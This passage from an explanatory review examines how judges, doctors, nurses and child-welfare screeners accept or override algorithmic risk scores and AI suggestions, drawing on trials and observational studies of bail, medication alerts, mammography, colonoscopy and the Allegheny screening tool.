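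The weaker judges were also more easily influenced by other defendants' cases. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges showed no measurable change.

Better prediction may not be the whole explanation. The better judges used money bail less and were about 13 points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to set drug and alcohol conditions. If supervision or treatment keeps people out of trouble, these judges could get better results without being better at predicting who is dangerous. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) criticise risk scores for leaving out the effect of the court's decision. A score estimates what a defendant will do if the court does nothing, but a judge also needs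 to know whether bail would change what the defendant does. Some defendants will behave with or without bail, and bail could make others more likely to commit a new crime.

The "better" group includes every judge with more than a 10% estimated chance of beating the algorithm, so some of its members probably don't beat it.

### Two trials of the Public Safety Assessment

Angelova and colleagues could not observe what the same judges would have done without a score, so their 18% override rate doesn't measure how much the score influenced the judges' decisions. Randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) can measure that influence. Dozens of US jurisdictions use the PSA, which calculates its scores from the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. Each jurisdiction applies its own formula to turn the scores into a recommendation.

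In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The researchers randomised whether the judge saw the PSA in each case. The judge then chose between cash bail and release on a signature, which requires no deposit.

Judges made the same choice as the software in about 76% of cases when they saw its recommendation and in 70% when they did not. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only about 6 percentage points.

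Imai and colleagues report a second trial, covering 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, in which judges decided from paper files without a hearing. The percentages below are calculated from the counts and shares in the two papers.

| | Wisconsin, PSA hidden | Wisconsin, PSA shown | Utah, PSA hidden | Utah, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and PSA agreed | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| PSA favoured release, judge set cash bail | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
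| PSA opposed simple release, judge released | 57% | 48% | 15% | 16% |

The second and third rows are shares of the cases in which the PSA made that recommendation. Judges in Wisconsin were more lenient than the PSA, while judges in Utah were much harsher. The override rate was about twice as high in Utah, yet showing judges the recommendation raised agreement by about 6 percentage points in both places. The override rate therefore mostly measured how much the local judges already disagreed with the local formula, and was a poor measure of how much the advice influenced them.

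### Did the score make judges more accurate?

Randomisation also helps with the selective labels problem. Suppose that about 100 defendants in each half of a trial would skip court if released on a signature. If 80 do so in the half without the score and 70 in the half with it, the judges must have set cash bail for about 20 such defendants without the score and 30 with it. The researchers can tell that the score helped judges set cash bail for about ten more of these defendants without knowing who they were, or even that the total was 100.

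Using this reasoning, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the recommendation did not measurably improve the Wisconsin judges' accuracy, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime. The judges also did not become clearly better at knowing when to reject the recommendation. An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, with some hints that the PSA made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom it rated as risky.

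No court in the trial let the PSA decide alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how it would have performed. Even so, it would clearly have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judges did, especially on non-white defendants. The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a 2024 language model, and it too was harsher than the judges. Newer models have since replaced Llama 3 and might decide differently. The trial results were interim and covered about 40% of the enrolled cases.

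The algorithm beat most judges in one city but lost to them in Wisconsin, probably mostly because the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues made the algorithm release the same share of people as each judge, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the PSA's recommendations unchanged. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judges set it in about 25%. Only about 5% of the defendants were later arrested for a violent crime, so a rule that sets bail for 36% must be wrong about most of the people it sets bail for.

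A risk score can rank people well and still perform badly if officials set the cut-off too strictly. They choose it for the whole jurisdiction, before any particular defendant comes to court. In Wisconsin, the judges were in effect correcting the cut-off one case at a time.

### When a judge has other aims

Bail suits this kind of research because the law in Angelova's city gives judges one aim, to limit misconduct while releasing most people. Sentencing judges have several aims. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac studied what happened when Virginia gave judges risk scores for felony sentencing.

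According to a summary in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), higher scores at first led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but judges used the scores less over time. The hoped-for gains in public safety did not appear. Judges were also lenient with young defendants, although the tool rated many of them as high risk.

Many people think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime, and a judge can believe this while fully accepting that the 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend. Grading these overrides only by reoffending would ignore that reason and count the leniency as an error. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) draws a similar lesson from Virginia, that a tool which predicts one outcome is poorly suited to a decision with several purposes. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the judges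 were responding to a moral reason that the score could not track.

The score's influence faded over time, which also suggests that short trials can mislead. If the Virginia researchers had stopped early, they would have seen judges adjusting their sentences to the score and might have expected this to continue.

### Recommendations as protection from blame

A risk score gives the judge information, while a recommendation also sets a default decision. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, uses a policy change in Kentucky to separate their effects. Judges there could already see whether the software rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, the state began recommending that they not require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. The method for calculating risk stayed the same.

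If judges cared only about the information, the new recommendation should not have changed their decisions. Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones before and after the change, and found that decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50% in the low- and moderate-risk cases. The new policy also required judges to consider the risk levels, so part of the rise could have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the cases where they had not, she attributes a rise of 30–40% in marginal cases to the recommendation itself.

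She also looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges should need little help from software to see that these people are low risk, but money bail still became less common for them, with lenient decisions rising by about 15 percentage points.

She attributes this to blame, because a judge who releases someone on the state's advice can point to that advice if the person commits a crime. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this idea mathematically, treating a recommendation as a default that carries a penalty if rejected.

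Let *p* be the judge's estimate of the chance that the defendant misbehaves, after taking the software's advice into account. Let *j* be the cost of jailing someone who would have behaved, and *r* the cost of releasing someone who misbehaves. Releasing has an expected cost of *pr*, and jailing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*j*. The judge should release whenever the first is no larger than the second, which means

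*p* ≤ *j*/(*j* + *r*)

Now suppose the software recommends jail, and the judge will suffer an extra personal cost *b* if she releases the defendant anyway and it goes wrong. She then releases only if

*p* ≤ *j*/(*j* + *r* + *b*)

With *j* = 1 and *r* = 4, the judge should release anyone whose risk is 20% or less. If *b* is 5, the limit falls to 10%. A judge who puts the risk at 15% will then jail the defendant, even though she has already taken all the software's information into account and thinks release is right. Advice to release can raise the limit. If it halves the weight she gives to a bad outcome, from 4 to 2, she will release anyone whose risk is 33% or less.

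Better training would not fix this kind of deference, because the judge has not misunderstood the algorithm. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest withholding the recommendation when the algorithm is unsure, so that judges use their own information in borderline cases. Using data from Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues similarly estimate that the court should show judges the PSA only for defendants with many risk factors, although this would reduce the error rate by just one percentage point.

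Albright's results fit the blame theory but don't prove it. Judges may also have read the new policy as a sign of what their superiors wanted, or found it easier to take the suggested option. Her estimates use data from one state that are more than a decade old. The Utah trial is newer and gives some support for the size of the effect. Where the PSA favoured release, judges who saw it released about 28% of defendants, compared with 20% for judges who didn't, a relative rise of nearly 40%. But those judges received the score and the recommendation together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

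### Deference in court

Bail judges often override algorithmic recommendations. They rejected about half of the recommendations to detain in Angelova's city and in Wisconsin, and most of the recommendations to release in Utah. This doesn't fit well with the suggestion from Dietvorst and colleagues' work that people defer most when they can't see the algorithm's errors, because bail judges get very little feedback. They never learn what the people they jailed would have done, and in Angelova's city the judge who hears about a new crime is generally not the one who released the defendant. Professional confidence may matter more than feedback, or judges may have strong views about whom to jail before they look at the score.

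This kind of independence is useful only if the judge can improve on the algorithm, and in the one city where researchers graded individual judges, most seemed unable to. But the better judges did improve on it, and their advantage was fairly stable from one half of the study period to the other, so it doesn't follow that courts should remove the power to override. A court could try to teach the other judges what the better ones do, or require a second opinion for certain overrides, though none of these studies tested either idea.

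How far the results apply outside the United States is mostly a guess. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found the research overwhelmingly American, and much of it concerns money bail, which works differently or hardly exists in many other countries. Many American judges also have to face voters, and judges who don't may worry less about blame. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites a 2001 British study in which Dhami and Ayton accurately modelled bail decisions with a simple decision tree that used only a few facts. This suggests that British courts also leave a lot of information unused, but those courts were not using a risk score, so the study can't show how they would respond to one. Even within the United States, judges given the same score were lenient in Wisconsin and severe in Utah, so a court would have to run its own trial to learn how its judges will respond.

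## Drug alerts and AI-read scans in hospitals

Hospital doctors dismiss most of the warnings that appear when they prescribe a drug. But when AI misreads a scan, even experienced radiologists often make the same mistake. This difference seems to come more from the tools than from the doctors, because most drug warnings are false alarms, while software that reads scans is usually right.

### Medication alerts

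In many hospitals, doctors order drugs on a computer that checks each order against the patient's record. If a doctor orders amoxicillin for someone whose record lists a penicillin allergy, a warning appears. Other alerts warn of drugs that interact badly, doses that are too high, duplicate prescriptions, and drugs that are risky for old people or people with weak kidneys. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, often by picking a reason from a menu. Most of these alerts follow fixed rules and are not AI in the current sense.

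Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies with data from 2000 to 2017. Doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors later checked the records and judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The most common reasons doctors gave were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

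The ranges are wide partly because the alerts are so different. One of the 23 studies, covering outpatients from 2009 to 2011, shows how much the type matters:

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% |

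Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts about equally often, but reviewers agreed with nearly all the allergy overrides and very few of the kidney ones. An allergy alert can come from an old or mistaken entry in the record, which a doctor can discover by asking the patient.

Reviewers counted an override as appropriate if they accepted the doctor's reason, and their standards probably varied between studies. For interaction alerts, the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 0% to 95%, although reviewers within each study mostly agreed.

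A clinician may also reject advice without disagreeing with it. Singh, Gupta and colleagues, who work for a care company, describe in *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) a nurse practitioner who is correctly advised to start a patient on a heart failure drug. He has never started one himself, so he rejects the advice and refers the patient to a cardiologist. A colleague accepts the same advice, but only because she accepts 95% of what the software recommends. Software that learned from their responses might stop recommending a good drug because clinicians lacked the confidence to prescribe it. Singh and colleagues propose estimating each clinician's skill as well as their preferences, but have not yet published a test of this.

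### How false alarms hide true ones

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals, where software issued more than 4.4 million alerts for 5.1 million prescribed drugs. Inpatients accounted for a disproportionate share, with 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered. Doctors overrode 95% of all alerts and recorded no reason for more than a third.

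Most drug alerts may not deserve much attention. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers examined 382 alerts from 2019 and 2020 and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant, so a doctor who dismissed them all unread would have been right 93% of the time. Dismissing every alert would also have done less harm than obeying every alert, unless missing a relevant one was at least about 13 times as harmful as needlessly changing an order. The researchers chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts is probably higher for other drugs.

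A doctor who has stopped reading alerts, a problem researchers call alert fatigue, will also miss the 28 that matter. In the Saudi hospitals, reviewers most often judged an override inappropriate when the alert was for a drug allergy, where a mistake can cause anything from hives to anaphylactic shock. Five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review examined harm to patients, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm.

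These studies did not randomise how many alerts doctors saw, so they can't show how many bad overrides came from fatigue and how many from poor judgement. Removing unimportant alerts doesn't completely solve the problem. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied American primary care practices that had already tried to reduce these through screening, and doctors there still overrode about 60% of interaction alerts. Reviewers checked 496 overrides by the doctors who overrode most and judged 68% appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

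Predictive software can produce false alarms too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a 2021 evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed the program before any independent evaluation. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the program detected 33% of sepsis cases and gave a false alarm for 17% of patients without sepsis.

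The program flagged 17% of patients who did not have sepsis, but because sepsis is uncommon, about 88% of its alerts were false. The published figures imply that about 66 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis. The program would flag 22 of them and miss 44, while also flagging about 159 patients who did not have it. A nurse or doctor who sees one alert at a time can't easily tell how many are false, so hospitals have good reason to measure this themselves.

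Poly and colleagues suggest first revising the types of alert that doctors nearly always have good reason to override. They also mention "hard stops", alerts that a doctor can't simply click past, as a promising way to prevent inappropriate overrides. But a mistaken hard stop could delay a drug the patient needs, so hospitals can use hard stops safely only where false alarms are rare.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

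Radiologists face the opposite danger of trusting a usually reliable program when it is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

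| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread most of the cases where the AI's suggestion was misleading. That group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that made an image look more dangerous than it was.

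The drop overstates what would happen in a clinic. The radiologists never rated images without a suggestion, so the drop combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. Their ratings had no consequences for patients, and 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than with software in clinical use. The effect may not be specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same bad advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from AI or a human expert.

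Later studies used more realistic conditions. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment published in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers from the UK's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 mammograms unaided, then six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, gives the readers' median experience as 14 years.

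For cancers that the tool failed to mark, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. Eye tracking showed that readers also fixed their gaze slightly less often on these images. Readers did better with AI on healthy images that the tool had wrongly marked, correctly giving the all-clear 39% of the time, up from 21% unaided. They could inspect a marked area and reject it, but nothing prompted them to look harder where there was no mark. Skitka's students likewise missed far more events when their aid gave no prompt.

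*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans and found that false alarms from the AI misled mainly inexperienced readers. These inexperienced readers rated 63% of the relevant scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when the screen showed a false AI finding. Very experienced readers' ratings did not change. This was a small pilot study, and the researchers deliberately included many cases that the tool got wrong.

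AI marks can also help radiologists look in the right places. RSNA describes a 2025 study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. The radiologists were more accurate with AI, and eye tracking showed that it drew their gaze towards the lesions.

### Why accurate predictions did not help

Even an AI program that outperforms most radiologists may not make them more accurate. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The results first appeared in 2023. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients, estimated the probability of each condition and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers varied whether the radiologists could also see the patient's clinical history and the probabilities from CheXpert,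 a 2019 AI model.

Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average judgement of five specialist chest radiologists. By that standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Showing them its predictions narrowed the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI was not given, reduced their error by 4%.

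The average combined gains in some cases with losses in others. Predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent or when the radiologist was unsure. They did harm when the AI was unsure or when the radiologist was already confident that the condition was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same X-ray. The model works with odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

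log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the AI is to give this prediction when the condition is present than when it is absent. An ideal radiologist would have *b* = *d* = 1 and would calculate the ratio taking into account what she had already seen. The researchers estimated that *d* was close to 1 and *b* was smaller.

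Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability of disease at 20%, which is odds of 0.25. The AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 4 on its own. But the AI is mostly responding to the same shadow, so the ratio falls to 1.5 after accounting for the radiologist's own reading. The final odds are therefore 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, or a probability of 27%.

A radiologist who ignores the overlap starts from 4 instead of 1.5. If she gives the AI only half weight (*b* = 0.5), the 4 becomes 2, so her final odds are 0.5 and her probability is 33%. If she orders follow-up for anything above 30%, using the AI has changed her decision from right to wrong, even though she gave it too little weight.

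This helps to reconcile the experiment with Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, since people can undervalue a good adviser overall and still follow some of its bad advice. The designs also differed. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the first ten suggestions were all correct, and each suggestion named a single category. Agarwal and colleagues gave participants probabilities instead, after showing them 50 worked examples.

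Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, hospitals should give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. This conclusion depends on an old model and on agreement with a panel of experts, not on patient outcomes. It is still evidence against the assumption that adding a human to a good machine must improve the results. Even an ideal combination of the two, which would have beaten 86% of the radiologists, offered a fairly small gain over the AI alone.

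### Nurses and misleading predictions

Morey, Rayo and Woods at Ohio State University tested how people respond as AI predictions become less accurate. The university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the experiment. 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed the vital signs and laboratory results of ten patients and rated their concern for each from 0 to 10. Some cases came with no AI help, some with a predicted chance of an emergency, some with notes highlighting relevant data, and some with both.

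*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases, measured by whether they were more concerned about the patients in danger. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53–67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96–120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. A fall of 100% means they no longer told the two groups apart, and a larger fall means they were more concerned about the patients who were safe.

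The participants didn't reliably recognise the algorithm's errors, even though it struggled with some cases that nurses found easy. They misjudged these easy cases when the prediction was wrong. The highlighted data made little difference when the prediction was also on the screen, even when the data contradicted it. Rayo said the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed the effect of the notes.

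These figures suggest that a tool making only its best and worst predictions would help on average as long as fewer than about a third were the worst kind. Morey and colleagues object to judging tools by averages, because many small improvements can hide a rare disaster. They recommend testing people and software together on cases the software handles well, moderately well and badly. Nearly all their participants were students and no real patient was at risk, so the experiment is better evidence that such failures can happen than of how often they happen.

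### Radiologists and lung clots in real use

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines real decisions by 389 radiologists at a large American hospital system. The data cover 117,063 scans from before and after the hospitals began introducing an AI tool in 2019. The tool looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. If it finds one, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with the suspicious area highlighted.

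Radiologists agreed with 97% of the tool's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year and 12% in the second, and the rate stayed about the same after that. They might have learned that the tool was usually right, or started checking less carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say their data fit either explanation. Choosing between them would require knowing how many of the flagged clots were real.

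Follow-up scans don't settle this. Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days. Among those whose radiologist had originally diagnosed a clot when the tool had not, both a radiologist and the tool found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, but treatment may also have cleared the clot.

Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI flagged and others almost none. Such differences persisted after years of use, and years of experience did not clearly explain them. Radiologists who looked at a moderate share of the alerts, measured by how often they moved the cursor over them, agreed with 91% of flagged clots, compared with 81% for those who looked at very few or very many. The researchers suggest that those who looked at few alerts were bypassing the tool, while those who looked at many were checking it closely.

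Patients' death rates were roughly unchanged after the tool was introduced, although each radiologist was reading nearly twice as many of these scans per month. That is reassuring about the system as a whole, but a before-and-after comparison could easily miss a small effect in either direction.

Fear of blame could make radiologists defer to AI, as it may with bail judges, though Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues did not test this. The law protects doctors less than official advice protects judges. Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. He cites a September 2026 article in which Sokol reports that the body handling negligence claims for the NHS in England has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

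### When the AI is switched off

Doctors who come to depend on AI may do worse without it. The best-known evidence for this deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer).

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, which Sánchez describes in detail, covered four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths during colonoscopies. It compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5).

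Supporters of the deskilling explanation can point out that the difference remained after statistical adjustment and that the measure matters to patients. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Sánchez notes that different patients, a seasonal change or some other trend could have lowered the rate, and calls the result an early signal.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They could have paid less attention when the familiar marks were missing, or hurried through examinations without AI because they considered them less important. Because the period was short, a change in habits is more likely than the loss of a skill built over many years, though this is a guess. A stronger study would randomise which doctors use AI, follow them for longer and test whether their detection rate recovers after a spell without it. In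 searches up to August 2026, Sánchez found no other direct study of the question.

The gain when the AI is on may outweigh the possible loss when it is off. In a trial of 685 patients published in 2020, similar software raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a 2019 trial of 1,058 patients, the rate rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. If AI raises the rate by 9 to 14 percentage points when doctors use it and lowers it by 6 when they don't, doctors will find adenomas in more patients overall as long as they use it in more than about 30–40% of examinations. This rough calculation combines results from different countries and doctors. Much of the gain was in small adenomas, and neither trial measured whether fewer people got cancer.

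### The Swedish screening trial

The strongest evidence in favour of AI comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. Normally, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to AI-supported reading.

With AI support, the software first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images.

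| Result, according to Sánchez | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44%. Cancers that appear between screenings include those that the readers missed, so they should have become more common if radiologists had become careless on the images that the AI scored as low risk. The final results showed no increase beyond the margin the researchers had set in advance. These cancers were slightly less common with AI, but the difference could easily be chance.

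The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, so nobody knows whether finding more cancers saved lives. It also did not measure overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. It tested a single AI system in one country, where the normal standard of two readers is demanding. The result still matters more for screening policy than the experiments with deliberately chosen errors, because the women, the radiologists and the mix of easy and hard cases were real.

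### Why some tools work better

The results of MASAI and the NHS experiment seem to conflict because the two studies measured different things. The AI in the NHS test had missed 14 of the 40 cancers, a much higher share than a good screening system should miss. Readers can do badly on the few cancers that a tool misses and still find more cancers overall if the tool helps them with the rest. The overall effect therefore depends heavily on the tool's error rate, which a hospital should measure on its own patients because the developer's figures may not apply to them.

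A more sensitive setting marks more cancers but also more healthy tissue, and the added alerts limit how far a developer can reduce missed cancers. In the NHS experiment, the median reading took 25 seconds when the images had no marks and 34 seconds when they had four or more. A tool that marked everything would miss no cancers but would soon have the same problem as medication alerts.

Timing may partly explain why doctors ignore drug alerts but follow marks on scans. A drug alert appears after the doctor has chosen the drug, so accepting it means reversing a decision, whereas a mark on a scan can appear before the radiologist has formed a view. No study described here tested this explanation by varying the timing alone. An alert can also be useful without suggesting what to decide. In a 2023 trial at four stroke centres, software that detected blocked brain arteries and alerted the team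 helped doctors start treatment about 11 minutes sooner.

To reduce excessive deference, hospitals could ask clinicians to judge each case before seeing the AI's output, which would at least show when the AI changed someone's mind. In one part of the chest X-ray experiment, 35 radiologists judged every patient before seeing the AI's predictions, and Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order of readings affected the quality of diagnosis. Sánchez favours this approach but acknowledges that nobody has shown it improves results for patients.

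How easily a clinician can check the advice may matter more. Sánchez suggests that AI helped in mammography and colonoscopy because doctors could quickly inspect the spots it marked. Checking a proposed diagnosis for a complicated illness can take as much work as making one. He cites a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors evidently didn't benefit much from its ability, though the trial did not establish why. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4. Sánchez found no later randomised comparison of this kind, but his search was not exhaustive.

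Training may help clinicians to recognise errors, but they can still be misled. Sánchez also describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received language model advice with serious errors planted in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse.

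## Child-protection screeners and police officers using risk scores

A social worker who takes a call about a neglected child, or a police officer who interviews a woman after an assault, has to judge what other people will do over the coming months or years. Neither can check that judgment right away, as a radiologist can by looking at a scan again. Some public agencies give these staff a risk score and the right to reject it, and how often they do so varies widely. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supervisors reject between a fifth and a third of the strongest recommendations their tool makes. In Spain, police officers leave about 95% of scores unchanged.

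### How Allegheny County screens a call

Teachers, relatives and neighbours phone the county's hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect. The law requires an investigation of some allegations, such as sexual abuse or bodily injury. For most other reports, a call screener gathers what she can from the caller and the county's records, then recommends whether to investigate. Her supervisor makes the final decision.

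Since August 2016, they have also had a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) explain that the tool's first version combined two models trained on reports from 2010 to 2014. One model estimated the chance that the county would remove the child from home, and the other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again. Both used records of the family's past contact with child welfare, the courts, public benefits and mental health services. The screener saw a single number from 1 to 20, the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report.

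If the removal score was 18 or more, the screen labelled the investigation "mandatory". A supervisor could still override the label by documenting her reasons. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that 29% of children in the reports where staff had a choice received this label.

The tool did change decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated which earlier reports would have received the mandatory label and found that staff had investigated 58% of them. After the county introduced the tool, staff investigated 71% of such reports. The overall share of reports investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the county was already investigating as many as its staff could handle.

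### Sixteen months of wrong scores

For more than a year after the launch, a fault fed the tool some wrong information, often zeros where the records showed something else. Most of the resulting scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. This allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues to study an experiment that nobody could ethically have set up on purpose. Using 11,802 reports up to December 2017, they recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the screeners had seen.

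Staff investigated 66% of the cases that the screen labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that had the label by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. These extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because investigators opened a case for more than half of the families involved, compared with only 15% of the other families with scores in that range.

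The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker. Staff overrode 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels, only slightly more than the roughly one third they overrode among all mandatory labels. Below the top scores, they hardly distinguished overestimated cases from correct ones. By the formula for useful overrides, overriding with so little discrimination would do net harm if every correct label called for an investigation. But the label only means that removal is likely, and a supervisor may have good reason not to send an investigator, for example because one visited the same family last week.

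De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff coped because they could still open the original records, which had the correct information, and because they had learned the job before the tool existed. Staff corrected individual cases but did not discover the fault. The screen showed only the final score, so they could see that a score looked odd but not that the tool had read a long history as zero.

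*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), another study of child abuse hotline screening, offers some support for the idea that it matters whether workers learned the job before using the tool. Less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions without the tool. This could mean that newer staff defer more, or that senior staff are more stubborn. Senior workers were also far more likely to investigate at any given score.

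### The racial gap in investigations

Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions with a rule that used only the tool's score and investigated every family scoring 15 or more. This rule would have led to investigations of 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff using the tool investigated 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points. The gap was smaller with staff involved at every cut-off the researchers tried, although 15 gave one of the largest gaps for the tool alone.

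The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors and sent a corrected set. They reran the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table gives the gap between Black and white children in percentage points.

| Who decided | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
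| Staff before the tool | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 20.0 | 17.9 |

The main finding held after the data were corrected. However, the 20% gap is hypothetical, because the county never let the tool decide alone, so the drop to 9% is not a change that families experienced. On the corrected data, the gap was about the same before and after the county introduced the tool. The study is good evidence that automating the decision would have been a mistake on this measure, but weak evidence that giving staff the tool made investigations fairer.

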